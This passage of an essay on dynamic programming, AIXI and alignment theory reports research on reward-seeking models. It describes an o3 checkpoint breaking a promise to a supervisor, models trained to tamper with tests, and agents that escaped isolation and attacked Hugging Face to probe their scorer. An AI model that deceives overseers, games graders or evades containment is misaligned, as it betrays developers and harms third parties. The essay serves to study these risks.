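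Researchers have begun to put numbers on these pressures. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to explain how training can spread a trait that the reward doesn't target. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that has the trait, say reasoning about the grader, and 0 for one that lacks it. Let $T_t$ be the trait's share of all answers after $t$ updates, and let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which the next update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

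$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega_t, s).$$

Suppose 20 answers in every 100 involve reasoning about the grader, and 12 of these earn a reward, compared with 40 of the other 80. An update that makes every rewarded answer 10 per cent more likely, and the rest correspondingly less likely, raises the share of answers that reason about the grader from 20 to 20.3 per cent. The share rises only because such answers were rewarded slightly more often than the others. If training continued on this one question until every answer was right, and all the right answers grew in proportion, the share would stop at 12/52, or 23 per cent. It could start rising again on a new kind of question, provided that reasoning about the grader carried over and still helped.

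This suggests that variety in training tasks matters. If developers spread 10,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, only 100 updates can strengthen a trick that works on a single kind, but all 10,000 can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader checks. In a toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety lets reasoning about reward prevail over single-task tricks, however rare it is at the start, and the amount of variety needed follows roughly a power law.

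Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. It has passed tests on several training pipelines, but Price's equation and related methods mostly break a change into its components. They do not by themselves explain why reasoning about the grader should correlate with success in a given training run.

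Putting the coin in random places in a small share of CoinRun's training levels made the failure much less common, because the coin was no longer always at the right-hand end. But wherever the coin is, reaching it still earns the reward, so moving it cannot separate the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of earning the reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the grader makes a mistake, and training then favours an agent that pursues the reward.

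### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants its grader's approval and a model that wants what its developers want will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about the grader.

They invented pairs of fictional worlds. In one, the grader likes Python code that builds lists with comprehensions (a compact one-line form), while users prefer ordinary loops. In its mirror image the preferences are swapped. They then trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers from one world, and another copy on documents from the other. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it. If $R$ is the share of a copy's programs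 that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{grader likes them}} - \operatorname{logit} R_{\text{users like them}},$$

where $\operatorname{logit} R = \log\frac{R}{1-R}$. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else agreed with it.

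As a check, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party every time on short programming tasks. On three other sets of tasks it worked for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training and to the original model already leaning that way. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for them because it doesn't fault the measure.

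They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to follow the grader grew during the run, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those alternatives against each other, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more likely to follow whatever they had last read. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

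The most striking result comes from a test of honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, their preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
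|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise almost 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. They showed that it would keep its word if it thought the grader wanted that, even against its developers' stated wishes. A second test, which tempted models to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

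All this falls well short of AIXI. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, and they don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal. They do cite evidence from Anthropic that a model represents the relevant concepts internally and uses them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

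### Agents that investigated their scorer

A much larger case occurred outside any planned experiment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

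Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task without solving it. An agent that cared only about producing the answer could have stopped there, but these agents expected the scorer to read their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, at stealing answers.

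These agents behaved uncomfortably like the one in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, which experiments to find out what its reward depends on. But they were wrong about the scorer, fearing a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. Some of them also risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to get information for the others. An agent that maximized only its own score would not do that unless it already expected to fail, as some of these did.

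The incident can't show that reinforcement learning caused the behaviour, because there was no comparison with agents trained differently. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### Which predictions held up

The prediction that any sufficiently good policy will seek reward failed for simple agents in the 2022 CoinRun experiments, and it has also failed for at least one language model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce the o3 finding with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was a small project from a training course, and a null result with this method is hard to interpret, because Højmark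 and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work. But the Højmark team's evidence for a rising trend also comes from only one training run.

A more modest prediction has come partly true. Some models that understand how they are graded favour what the grader rewards over what people want when the two differ. The clearest examples are models that have had heavy reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it is often obvious what a grader checks. Training that rewards cheating strengthens the effect. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained on coding problems until they learned to tamper with the tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

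The starting model evidently matters a good deal. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to elicit cheating through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. This was harder than expected, possibly because the Qwen 3 models tended not to carry the habit of cheating from one problem to another. In separate experiments that trained models directly on examples of cheating, the gpt-oss family generalized the habit much more readily. Neither the MDP nor the definition of AIXI would lead one to expect this difference, because both leave out the network and what it learned before the rewards began.

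There is so far no good evidence for the strongest prediction, that a trained agent will plan over its whole future to seize control of its reward and guard it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into their code, but describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent. Such systems may also want something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible. For instance, a model that wanted to avoid having its goals changed would also try to score well during training, and might stop once the grader could no longer affect it.

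The picture misled researchers who inferred reward-seeking from the definition of an optimal policy. Turner was right that this was a mistake, and his correction holds up well for agents that start from random weights. But researchers who took his correction to mean that reward-seeking was not worth worrying about were also wrong, at least for language models. Training can produce the motive that the ideal agent suggested. Researchers had to study training to learn when this happens, and so far they have mostly used short programming tasks, where an agent has little opportunity to give up reward now to control more of it later.

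## How close is the parallel between dynamic programming and AIXI?

Researchers who study ideal agents do not expect anyone to run one. They argue that someone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it, and should do so before looking for a practical method. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) built its research programme on this idea. It looked for problems that researchers could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler.

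### The argument from precedent

The standard precedent is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that he rightly believed had a person inside. He argued partly that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible games. No computer could finish that search, but practical chess programs search much smaller trees. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that without the concept of a game tree, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

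A solution that assumes unlimited computation can still leave many questions unanswered. In 1964, Bellman had the exact equation for chess but thought it was impossible to approximate, even though Samuel's checkers program was already approximating a similar one.

MIRI also cites the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed before there were general-purpose computers. In *Agent foundations*, Altair suggests that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out that theory if they had needed to, even without knowing about transistors. He says Turing was trying to understand computation to build better computers. Commenters objected that Turing wrote his 1936 paper to settle a question in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted that he was not very confident in his version.

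The commenter who raised the selection effect also suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize. Another replied that most experiments fail too, and that a few great successes, such as Einstein's thought experiments, can justify many failures. The critic answered that a failed experiment rules something out, but a theorist who can't think of a relevant experiment may never find out that the theory doesn't apply. Altair said that he constantly checks his assumptions against reality and will look for applications once he has a theory that makes strong claims. Bellman reached that stage quickly and had a computed example by 1953.

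### Comparing the two theories

Dynamic programming can solve small problems exactly. As Abel and colleagues note, every MDP has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and dynamic programming can find it. AIXI has no such small cases, because even in a world with only two levers, its prior covers every program that could control them. Leike and Hutter point out that for any one finite lifetime AIXI's policy is a finite table, so some program prints it, but knowing that this program exists doesn't help anyone find it.

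AIXI Labs replies that it would study efficient, provably correct algorithms for such general worlds if anyone had them. It considers worst-case efficiency too strict a requirement, because AI has always used learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case. This reply has some force, since exact solutions are unavailable even for problems much simpler than AIXI's. If an agent in an MDP has only imperfect information about the state, planning over an infinite future is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

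Value iteration also has an error that shrinks with each sweep, and the factory owner can bound that error without knowing the right answer. Let $d$ be the largest change in any value during the latest sweep, and $E$ the largest error after it. The error before the sweep was at most $E + d$, so $E \le \gamma(E+d)$, which gives

$$E \le \frac{\gamma d}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the factory's fifth sweep the largest change was 5.1, so the owner knows her error is at most 46 (it was actually 29.8). She can keep sweeping until the bound is as small as she likes.

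The best available substitute for AIXI is a near-optimal version whose approximations eventually settle, though there is no way to tell when they have. Suppose every program found so far that matches the agent's history is 20 bits long. A 10-bit program that has run for a billion steps without output might still produce the same history, and it would then outweigh each of the others by a factor of 1,024. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must at least allow approximations that eventually settle, or it would be "useless to guide practical research". The near-optimal version meets this standard, but exact AIXI does not.

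The difficulty of computing AIXI comes from Solomonoff's half. If the agent knows the environment and can compute its probabilities, then by Leike and Hutter's results a near-optimal policy is computable, even for an endless future. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (Wyeth, 2026) proposes a different prior that mixes only computable probability distributions. The method treats each program's outputs as constraints on a distribution and stops adding them as soon as two conflict, so even a faulty program yields a valid distribution. The probabilities then add up to 1, leaving no missing probability to interpret as death or ignorance. A computer can approximate this prior but cannot determine when the approximation is good.

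Watkins derived Q-learning from the Bellman equation by replacing an average with a sample, and Q-learning still converges to the exact solution when it stores its values in a table. MC-AIXI-CTW, the program that learned a simplified Pac-Man, approximates AIXI in a similar way only in its search. More computing time improves the search, but it doesn't restore the programs that Veness and his colleagues left out of the mixture.

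Watkins also dropped the assumption that the decision maker has a model. AIXI's most criticized assumption is that the agent stands outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove that the failures people attribute to this assumption really occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

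The two theories differ most in their users. The Air Force was waiting for Bellman's answers. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that few people were working on and that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve. This avoids duplicated effort, but it also tends to select problems that no user is asking about. AIXI Labs hopes that leading AI developers will adopt its safety methods, which would give the theory users of a kind.

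AIXI's defenders have a better case when they say the theory now has working systems to explain. Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, argues that AIXI has turned out to be a fairly accurate picture of language models, because pretraining produces something close to a black-box predictor that exposes its probabilities, and later training uses rewards. He concedes that this later training produces a policy with no explicit planning. One commenter on *Agent foundations* had predicted that language models would, without extra training, predict data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution reasonably well. The commenter reports that they apparently do, but calls this loose evidence.

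In 1989, Barto and his colleagues could start from the Bellman equation and derive almost exactly the rule that their critic had used. AIXI Labs has no comparable derivation for language models. One of its open questions is how limits on computation and model size affect a learner's preference for simple explanations. It also reports that the predictions from Wyeth's earlier model of what language models could not do were mostly wrong, though it doesn't say whether he based that model on AIXI.

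### Getting reward and choosing what to reward

Bellman's theory is about how to get reward once someone has decided what to reward. Suppose each repair in the factory harms the mechanic's health, and the owner left this harm out of the reward, though she would count it as a loss of 6 if she thought about it. Repairing is still the optimal policy under dynamic programming, which values a worn machine at 47.4. With the harm included, that policy is worth only 15.8, while never repairing is worth 20. The owner would have done better with a cruder method that failed to find the policy of repairing.

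MIRI accepts that this is a different problem. In its view, AIXI already shows roughly how to solve any reinforcement learning problem by brute force. MIRI's example of an unsolved problem is programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. AIXI treats each hypothesis about the world as a sealed program and uses only the reward it predicts. To count diamonds, an agent would have to look inside the program and find the carbon atoms, and keep finding them after switching to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write such an agent, even for an unlimited computer. So in MIRI's argument, AIXI is the part already solved, and alignment needs a theory that does not exist yet.

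A supervisor could avoid the problem by rewarding the agent whenever it makes diamond. But according to *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, Daniel Dewey showed in 2011 that an AIXI-like agent would try to replace such a supervisor with a more reliable source of reward. Dewey instead proposed agents that learn what people value, but their designers would still have to specify what counts as evidence about those values.

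Alignment also requires that the trained system pursue the goal its designers chose, which researchers call inner alignment. A commenter on Wyeth's essay objected that AIXI can't capture this problem because its goal is part of its definition. Wyeth replied that AIXI has to learn where its rewards come from. A prior that strongly favours a false explanation could therefore keep it pursuing the wrong thing, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin.

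Wyeth also suspects that a superintelligent system would have to generalize its goal correctly, because a change in circumstances that made it pursue the wrong goal should break its abilities too. The CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal while keeping its abilities, though it was far simpler than the systems he has in mind. Wyeth grants that results about AIXI apply to real systems only in the limit, if at all. They ignore constant factors that would probably be large enough to ruin an attempt to give an AI human values. He says the theory leads him to think less about alignment and more about control.

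Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that progress on their problems might help people build intelligent systems in general. They argued that it would help even more in building aligned ones, because developers without a theory of what their methods should achieve must rely on intuition. The history of dynamic programming supports only the first claim.

### Explaining systems and preparing for them

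Dynamic programming explained programs that already worked. Researchers could run those programs and try again when they failed, because a failure did no more harm than letting a balanced pole fall. Soares and Fallenstein want the theory first because a mistake in a superintelligent system could be catastrophic. They acknowledge that "sometimes theory precedes application, but sometimes it does not," and they aim to make sure that it does for alignment.

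They doubt that testing could replace theory. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation included only the features that seemed relevant. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) adds that alignment is a small target, so developers who don't understand how an important part of their AI works will probably miss it.

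Soares and Fallenstein want to know precisely what problem a system is supposed to solve and why that system should be expected to solve it. They accept that understanding why it should work has to wait until the system exists. In reinforcement learning, Bellman had stated the problem precisely by 1957, but proofs that Q-learning solves it came only in the 1990s, and they covered only the tabular case. If agent foundations took the same course, developers would have a precise statement of the alignment problem before they built a dangerous system, but they would have the reason to trust that system only afterwards.

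AIXI Labs replies to critics that capabilities usually come before theory, but this is also a reason to doubt that a theory of safety will come before the capabilities. Its plan to test safety methods on current language models, without waiting for a complete theory, is a reasonable response.

### What reinforcement learning would have lacked

If Bellman had stayed in number theory, someone else would probably have found his equation, since Wald, Massé and Arrow's group were all working backwards from later decisions. It is harder to say what reinforcement learning would have lacked without any such theory.

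Without Bellman's work, reinforcement learning would still have had many of its methods. Samuel's checkers program bootstrapped without any known influence from Bellman, Michie and Chambers estimated the values of actions, and Williams derived REINFORCE without a Bellman equation. Witten's 1977 method is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because he designed it for an MDP. Q-learning and DQN would probably have come later, because the maximum over next actions that they use came from Bellman.

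Without the Bellman equation, researchers would also have found it harder to say what a learned score estimated. They can use the equation to calculate the true values for a small problem and check whether a learner finds them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used exact Bellman sweeps to show that learning can diverge even without noisy samples.

MIRI offers a similar counterfactual about probability theory. It thinks neural network researchers could have got quite far without the theory by inventing half-formed substitutes. But they would not have known when MDPs work and when they fail, or been able to prove bounds on errors, so they would have found it harder to design highly reliable systems. The history of reinforcement learning supports the claim about progress better than the claim about reliability. TD-Gammon and DQN worked well without guarantees, and the theory of divergence did more to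 explain failures than to prevent them.

AIXI would probably be easier to do without than dynamic programming, because its two main ingredients, a preference for simple explanations and a search through possible futures, were in use before Hutter combined them. Still, AIXI may have had one large effect on practice. According to MIRI, DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. If so, AIXI contributed to building capable systems, but alignment research has not yet had a contribution of similar size.

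## Can a theory that takes decades to pay off matter if powerful AI comes soon?

AIXI was 26 years old in 2026. The MDP was the same age in 1983, when Barto, Sutton and Anderson published a pole-balancing system that did not use the MDP framework. How long each theory took to pay off depends on what counts as a payoff. The table counts years from Bellman's 1957 paper and Hutter's 2000 paper, and the two entries in each row are only roughly comparable.

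| Payoff | Dynamic programming, from 1957 | AIXI, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on a small problem | Dreyfus's replacement policy and Howard's catalogues, about 1958: 1 year | MC-AIXI-CTW's simple games, 2011: 11 years |
| A new method derived from the theory | Q-learning, 1989: 32 years | Pessimistic agents, 2020: 20 years |
| Contact with a large learned system | TD-Gammon, 1992: 35 years | The experiment on Mixtral, 2024: 24 years |
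| Success on many different tasks | Deep Q-networks, 2013–15: 56 to 58 years | None after 26 years |
| Guarantees for large neural networks in general | None after 69 years | None after 26 years |

How long the theory took to pay off depends on which row is counted, since the first suggests a quick payoff and the fourth suggests a lifetime. The familiar figure of about thirty years comes from choosing Q-learning. But Watkins made the connection only about two years after reading about the pole and cart, and for most of the rest of that time hardly anyone was working on it.

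A theory of alignment has a stricter deadline than a theory of learning because it has to help before someone deploys a dangerous system. It may also need to produce something closer to the last row than to the first.

### Which causes of delay remain

Slow computers explain the later part of the delay better than the earlier part, since a computer of the late 1950s could have run Q-learning on a small problem, but not TD-Gammon or DQN. Computing power is now much less of an obstacle for learning systems. Faster computers hardly matter for AIXI, because even its computable version requires far more computation than is available.

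Separation between disciplines is probably a weaker cause of late adoption now, because language models can search all their literatures at once. But the models don't always cite the work they draw on. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. Several solutions to one problem reused the terminology and even the labels of an earlier paper by the problem's author, without citing it. An AI system that borrowed from Bellman in this way would have produced the method without showing its connection to dynamic programming, and Watkins got a whole family of methods from that connection.

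A lack of mathematics did little to delay Q-learning, but it is probably the main cause of delay in alignment now. AISI lists several questions on which it knows of no earlier work. One is whether anyone can put an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety constraints during further training. Another is what measurable statistic would indicate that a model is concealing an objective different from the one it was trained on. Researchers have to define that statistic before they can prove theorems about it.

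### Forecasts in late 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different views of how soon powerful AI will arrive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

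Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had also reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their forecasts had barely changed.

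The forecast changed this much in three months and could change again, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3. But the new date also rests on other evidence. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on automated tasks gives late 2027, and from self-reported productivity, mid-2028.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI capabilities to progress rapidly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) they argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

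Their view may leave more time for theoretical work on agent foundations, but it treats alignment as only one of several defences and resilience as the most neglected. If they are right, a successful theory of aligned agents would be worth less.

### Faster proofs

If AI can do mathematics, a theory that once needed thirty years to pay off might need far fewer. By October 2026 AI had helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, both famous open problems. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested AI on ordinary problems. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent papers and gave them to OpenAI models, then gave the unsolved ones to stronger models. The models proposed 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and 84 per cent of these passed a check by another copy of the same model. The median cost of a first attempt was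 about a dollar.

Some of the counterexamples were of little interest. One was a graph with a single point, which the conjecture was presumably meant to exclude. Human experts refereed the First Proof solutions, and at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. One solution impressed the referees with an approach that differed from the human one.

Proofs that a computer can check have also become much cheaper. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes work by the safety start-up Resolution on singular learning theory, which relates the geometry of a network's errors to how it generalizes. The theory depends on a difficult theorem called resolution of singularities. AI agents translated the theorem and its proof into the language of the proof checker Lean in about a week, writing around 600,000 lines at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution says the result already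 helps it extend the theory.

This is the most direct evidence that AI can speed up theory meant for alignment. But Heisuke Hironaka proved the theorem in 1964, and the agents worked from a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature, so they did not have to decide what to prove.

Individual mathematicians report smaller gains than these achievements might suggest. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI has raised overall productivity by about 50 per cent, even though it often does in minutes what used to take hours. AI would produce the same gain by doing one third of the work instantly. Pixton (2026) says that in 2026 AI began, on balance, to improve his understanding of mathematics, but that the effect is still relatively small.

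Agent foundations researchers have tried this too. *What comes with cheap math?* describes one researcher's two months of work on logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The researcher wanted to work out when people can justifiably trust an AI. Claude developed many of the arguments and checked them in Lean. The researcher felt able to keep making progress in a new way, but could not say confidently that it was faster than working by hand. Several times, Claude claimed much more than Lean had verified.

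Lean also can't check whether a theorem describes the world well. A Lean proof that repairing is the factory owner's optimal policy would be correct but would still leave out the mechanic's health.

### Finding the right definitions

Bellman's main contribution was to recognize and define the structure shared by problems about bombers, stockpiles and worn machines. If alignment theory also needs someone to recognize and define a shared structure, faster proofs will help only after that is done.

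Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that current AI is weak at identifying new kinds of things for mathematics to study. AI systems that discover mathematical objects search among candidates of a kind that someone else has already specified. Turing, by contrast, had to see that mathematics could study a clerk following a rulebook before he could define his machine. Turing's theory is one of the precedents that MIRI cites for agent foundations, so if Gangloff is right, AI is least able to help with the kind of work that MIRI most wants. He acknowledges that his account of how these systems work is a conjecture based on their results so far.

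There are hardly any direct tests of whether AI can develop theories. *First Proof* (2026), the project's first round, divided research into choosing questions, developing theories and definitions, and finding proofs, but tested only the last. Four months later, Abouzaid and colleagues still had no concrete proposal for testing the other two. Jenne and colleagues found that their models introduced very few definitions, but this is weak evidence because proving a conjecture that is already stated precisely may not require new ones.

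*Nothing from Something* (2026) comes closer. It describes small language models that were trained on arithmetic without the number zero, then tested on problems that required it. They had difficulty arriving at zero even in simple cases, though models that had first learned ordinary language did better. The models used GPT-2's 2019 design, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems of 2026 can do.

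*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests measuring this ability by scoring new concepts on how much they help to prove other theorems, or on how often people go on to use them. The second measure would be slow. For example, a score based on use in machine learning would have made the MDP look nearly worthless in 1980.

*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes training communities of AI systems only on mathematics from before some date, then comparing the concepts they form with the ones people developed. With a 1950 cut-off, the experiment could show whether the systems arrive at anything like the Bellman equation. If they did, that would be good evidence that AI can find useful definitions, although the systems would still need someone like Paxson to tell them which problems mattered.

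### What researchers and funders are doing

MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2024. A March 2026 forum post, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, reported an impression that many people now thought agent foundations theory could not be finished in time, and that warning the public and politicians mattered more. Wyeth is increasingly convinced that little time may be left, and is moving from curiosity-driven agent foundations towards more direct safety research.

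He hasn't abandoned AIXI, however. AIXI Labs plans for several possible futures. If alignment is very hard, it hopes that rigorous results about the dangers will persuade scientists sooner that AI development should pause. It also wants to build safer agents, but thinks this is likely to succeed only if there is somewhat more time and alignment is easy. The first plan requires much less of the theory, because a theorem can help persuade people even if nobody builds a system based on it.

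Another researcher, who was looking for a general theory of agency, wrote in 2021 that becoming less confused about agents was worth more than anything else he could do, and that even partial progress would be valuable. He expected to have 10 to 15 years. If the time left fell to between 18 and 24 months, he planned to stop and build the best thing he could from whatever he then understood. Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies that the time left has now fallen that far.

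Some funders still support theory. AIXI Labs has grants from AISI's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and the foundation Coefficient Giving also funds Wyeth. AISI funds theory but asks for results that apply to systems people can run. This seems sensible when time may be short, although a funder with the same policy in 2000 might have turned AIXI down.

### An illustrative calculation

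The expected benefit of working on theory is the chance that it pays off in time multiplied by what it would then be worth. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a theory has a 1 per cent chance of paying off in time if dangerous AI arrives in 2 years, a 10 per cent chance if it arrives in 10 years, and a 40 per cent chance if it arrives in 30 years.

| | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | Chance of payoff in time |
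|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the theory is ready | 1% | 10% | 40% | |
| Beliefs of someone who expects more time | 50% | 30% | 20% | 11.5% |
| Beliefs of someone who expects little time | 80% | 15% | 5% | 4.3% |

If a more practical project has a 30 per cent chance of success however much time is left, the first person should prefer theory only if its success would be worth at least 2.6 times as much as the practical project's, and the second only if it would be worth about seven times as much. Nearly half of the second person's 4.3 per cent comes from the 30-year case, which that person considers very unlikely, so the case for theory depends largely on having more time than one expects.

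If help from AI raised the theory's chances to 8, 20 and 50 per cent, the second person's total would rise to 11.9 per cent, slightly more than the first person's total without that help. If the prospect of a pause in AI development instead moved ten percentage points of the second person's belief from 2 years to 30, their total without help from AI would rise from 4.3 to 8.2 per cent.

The least certain figure is the 1 per cent for two years. It is probably too high for a theory that still lacks its main definitions, but it may be too low for one that only needs someone to connect it to a working system, as Watkins did in about two years.
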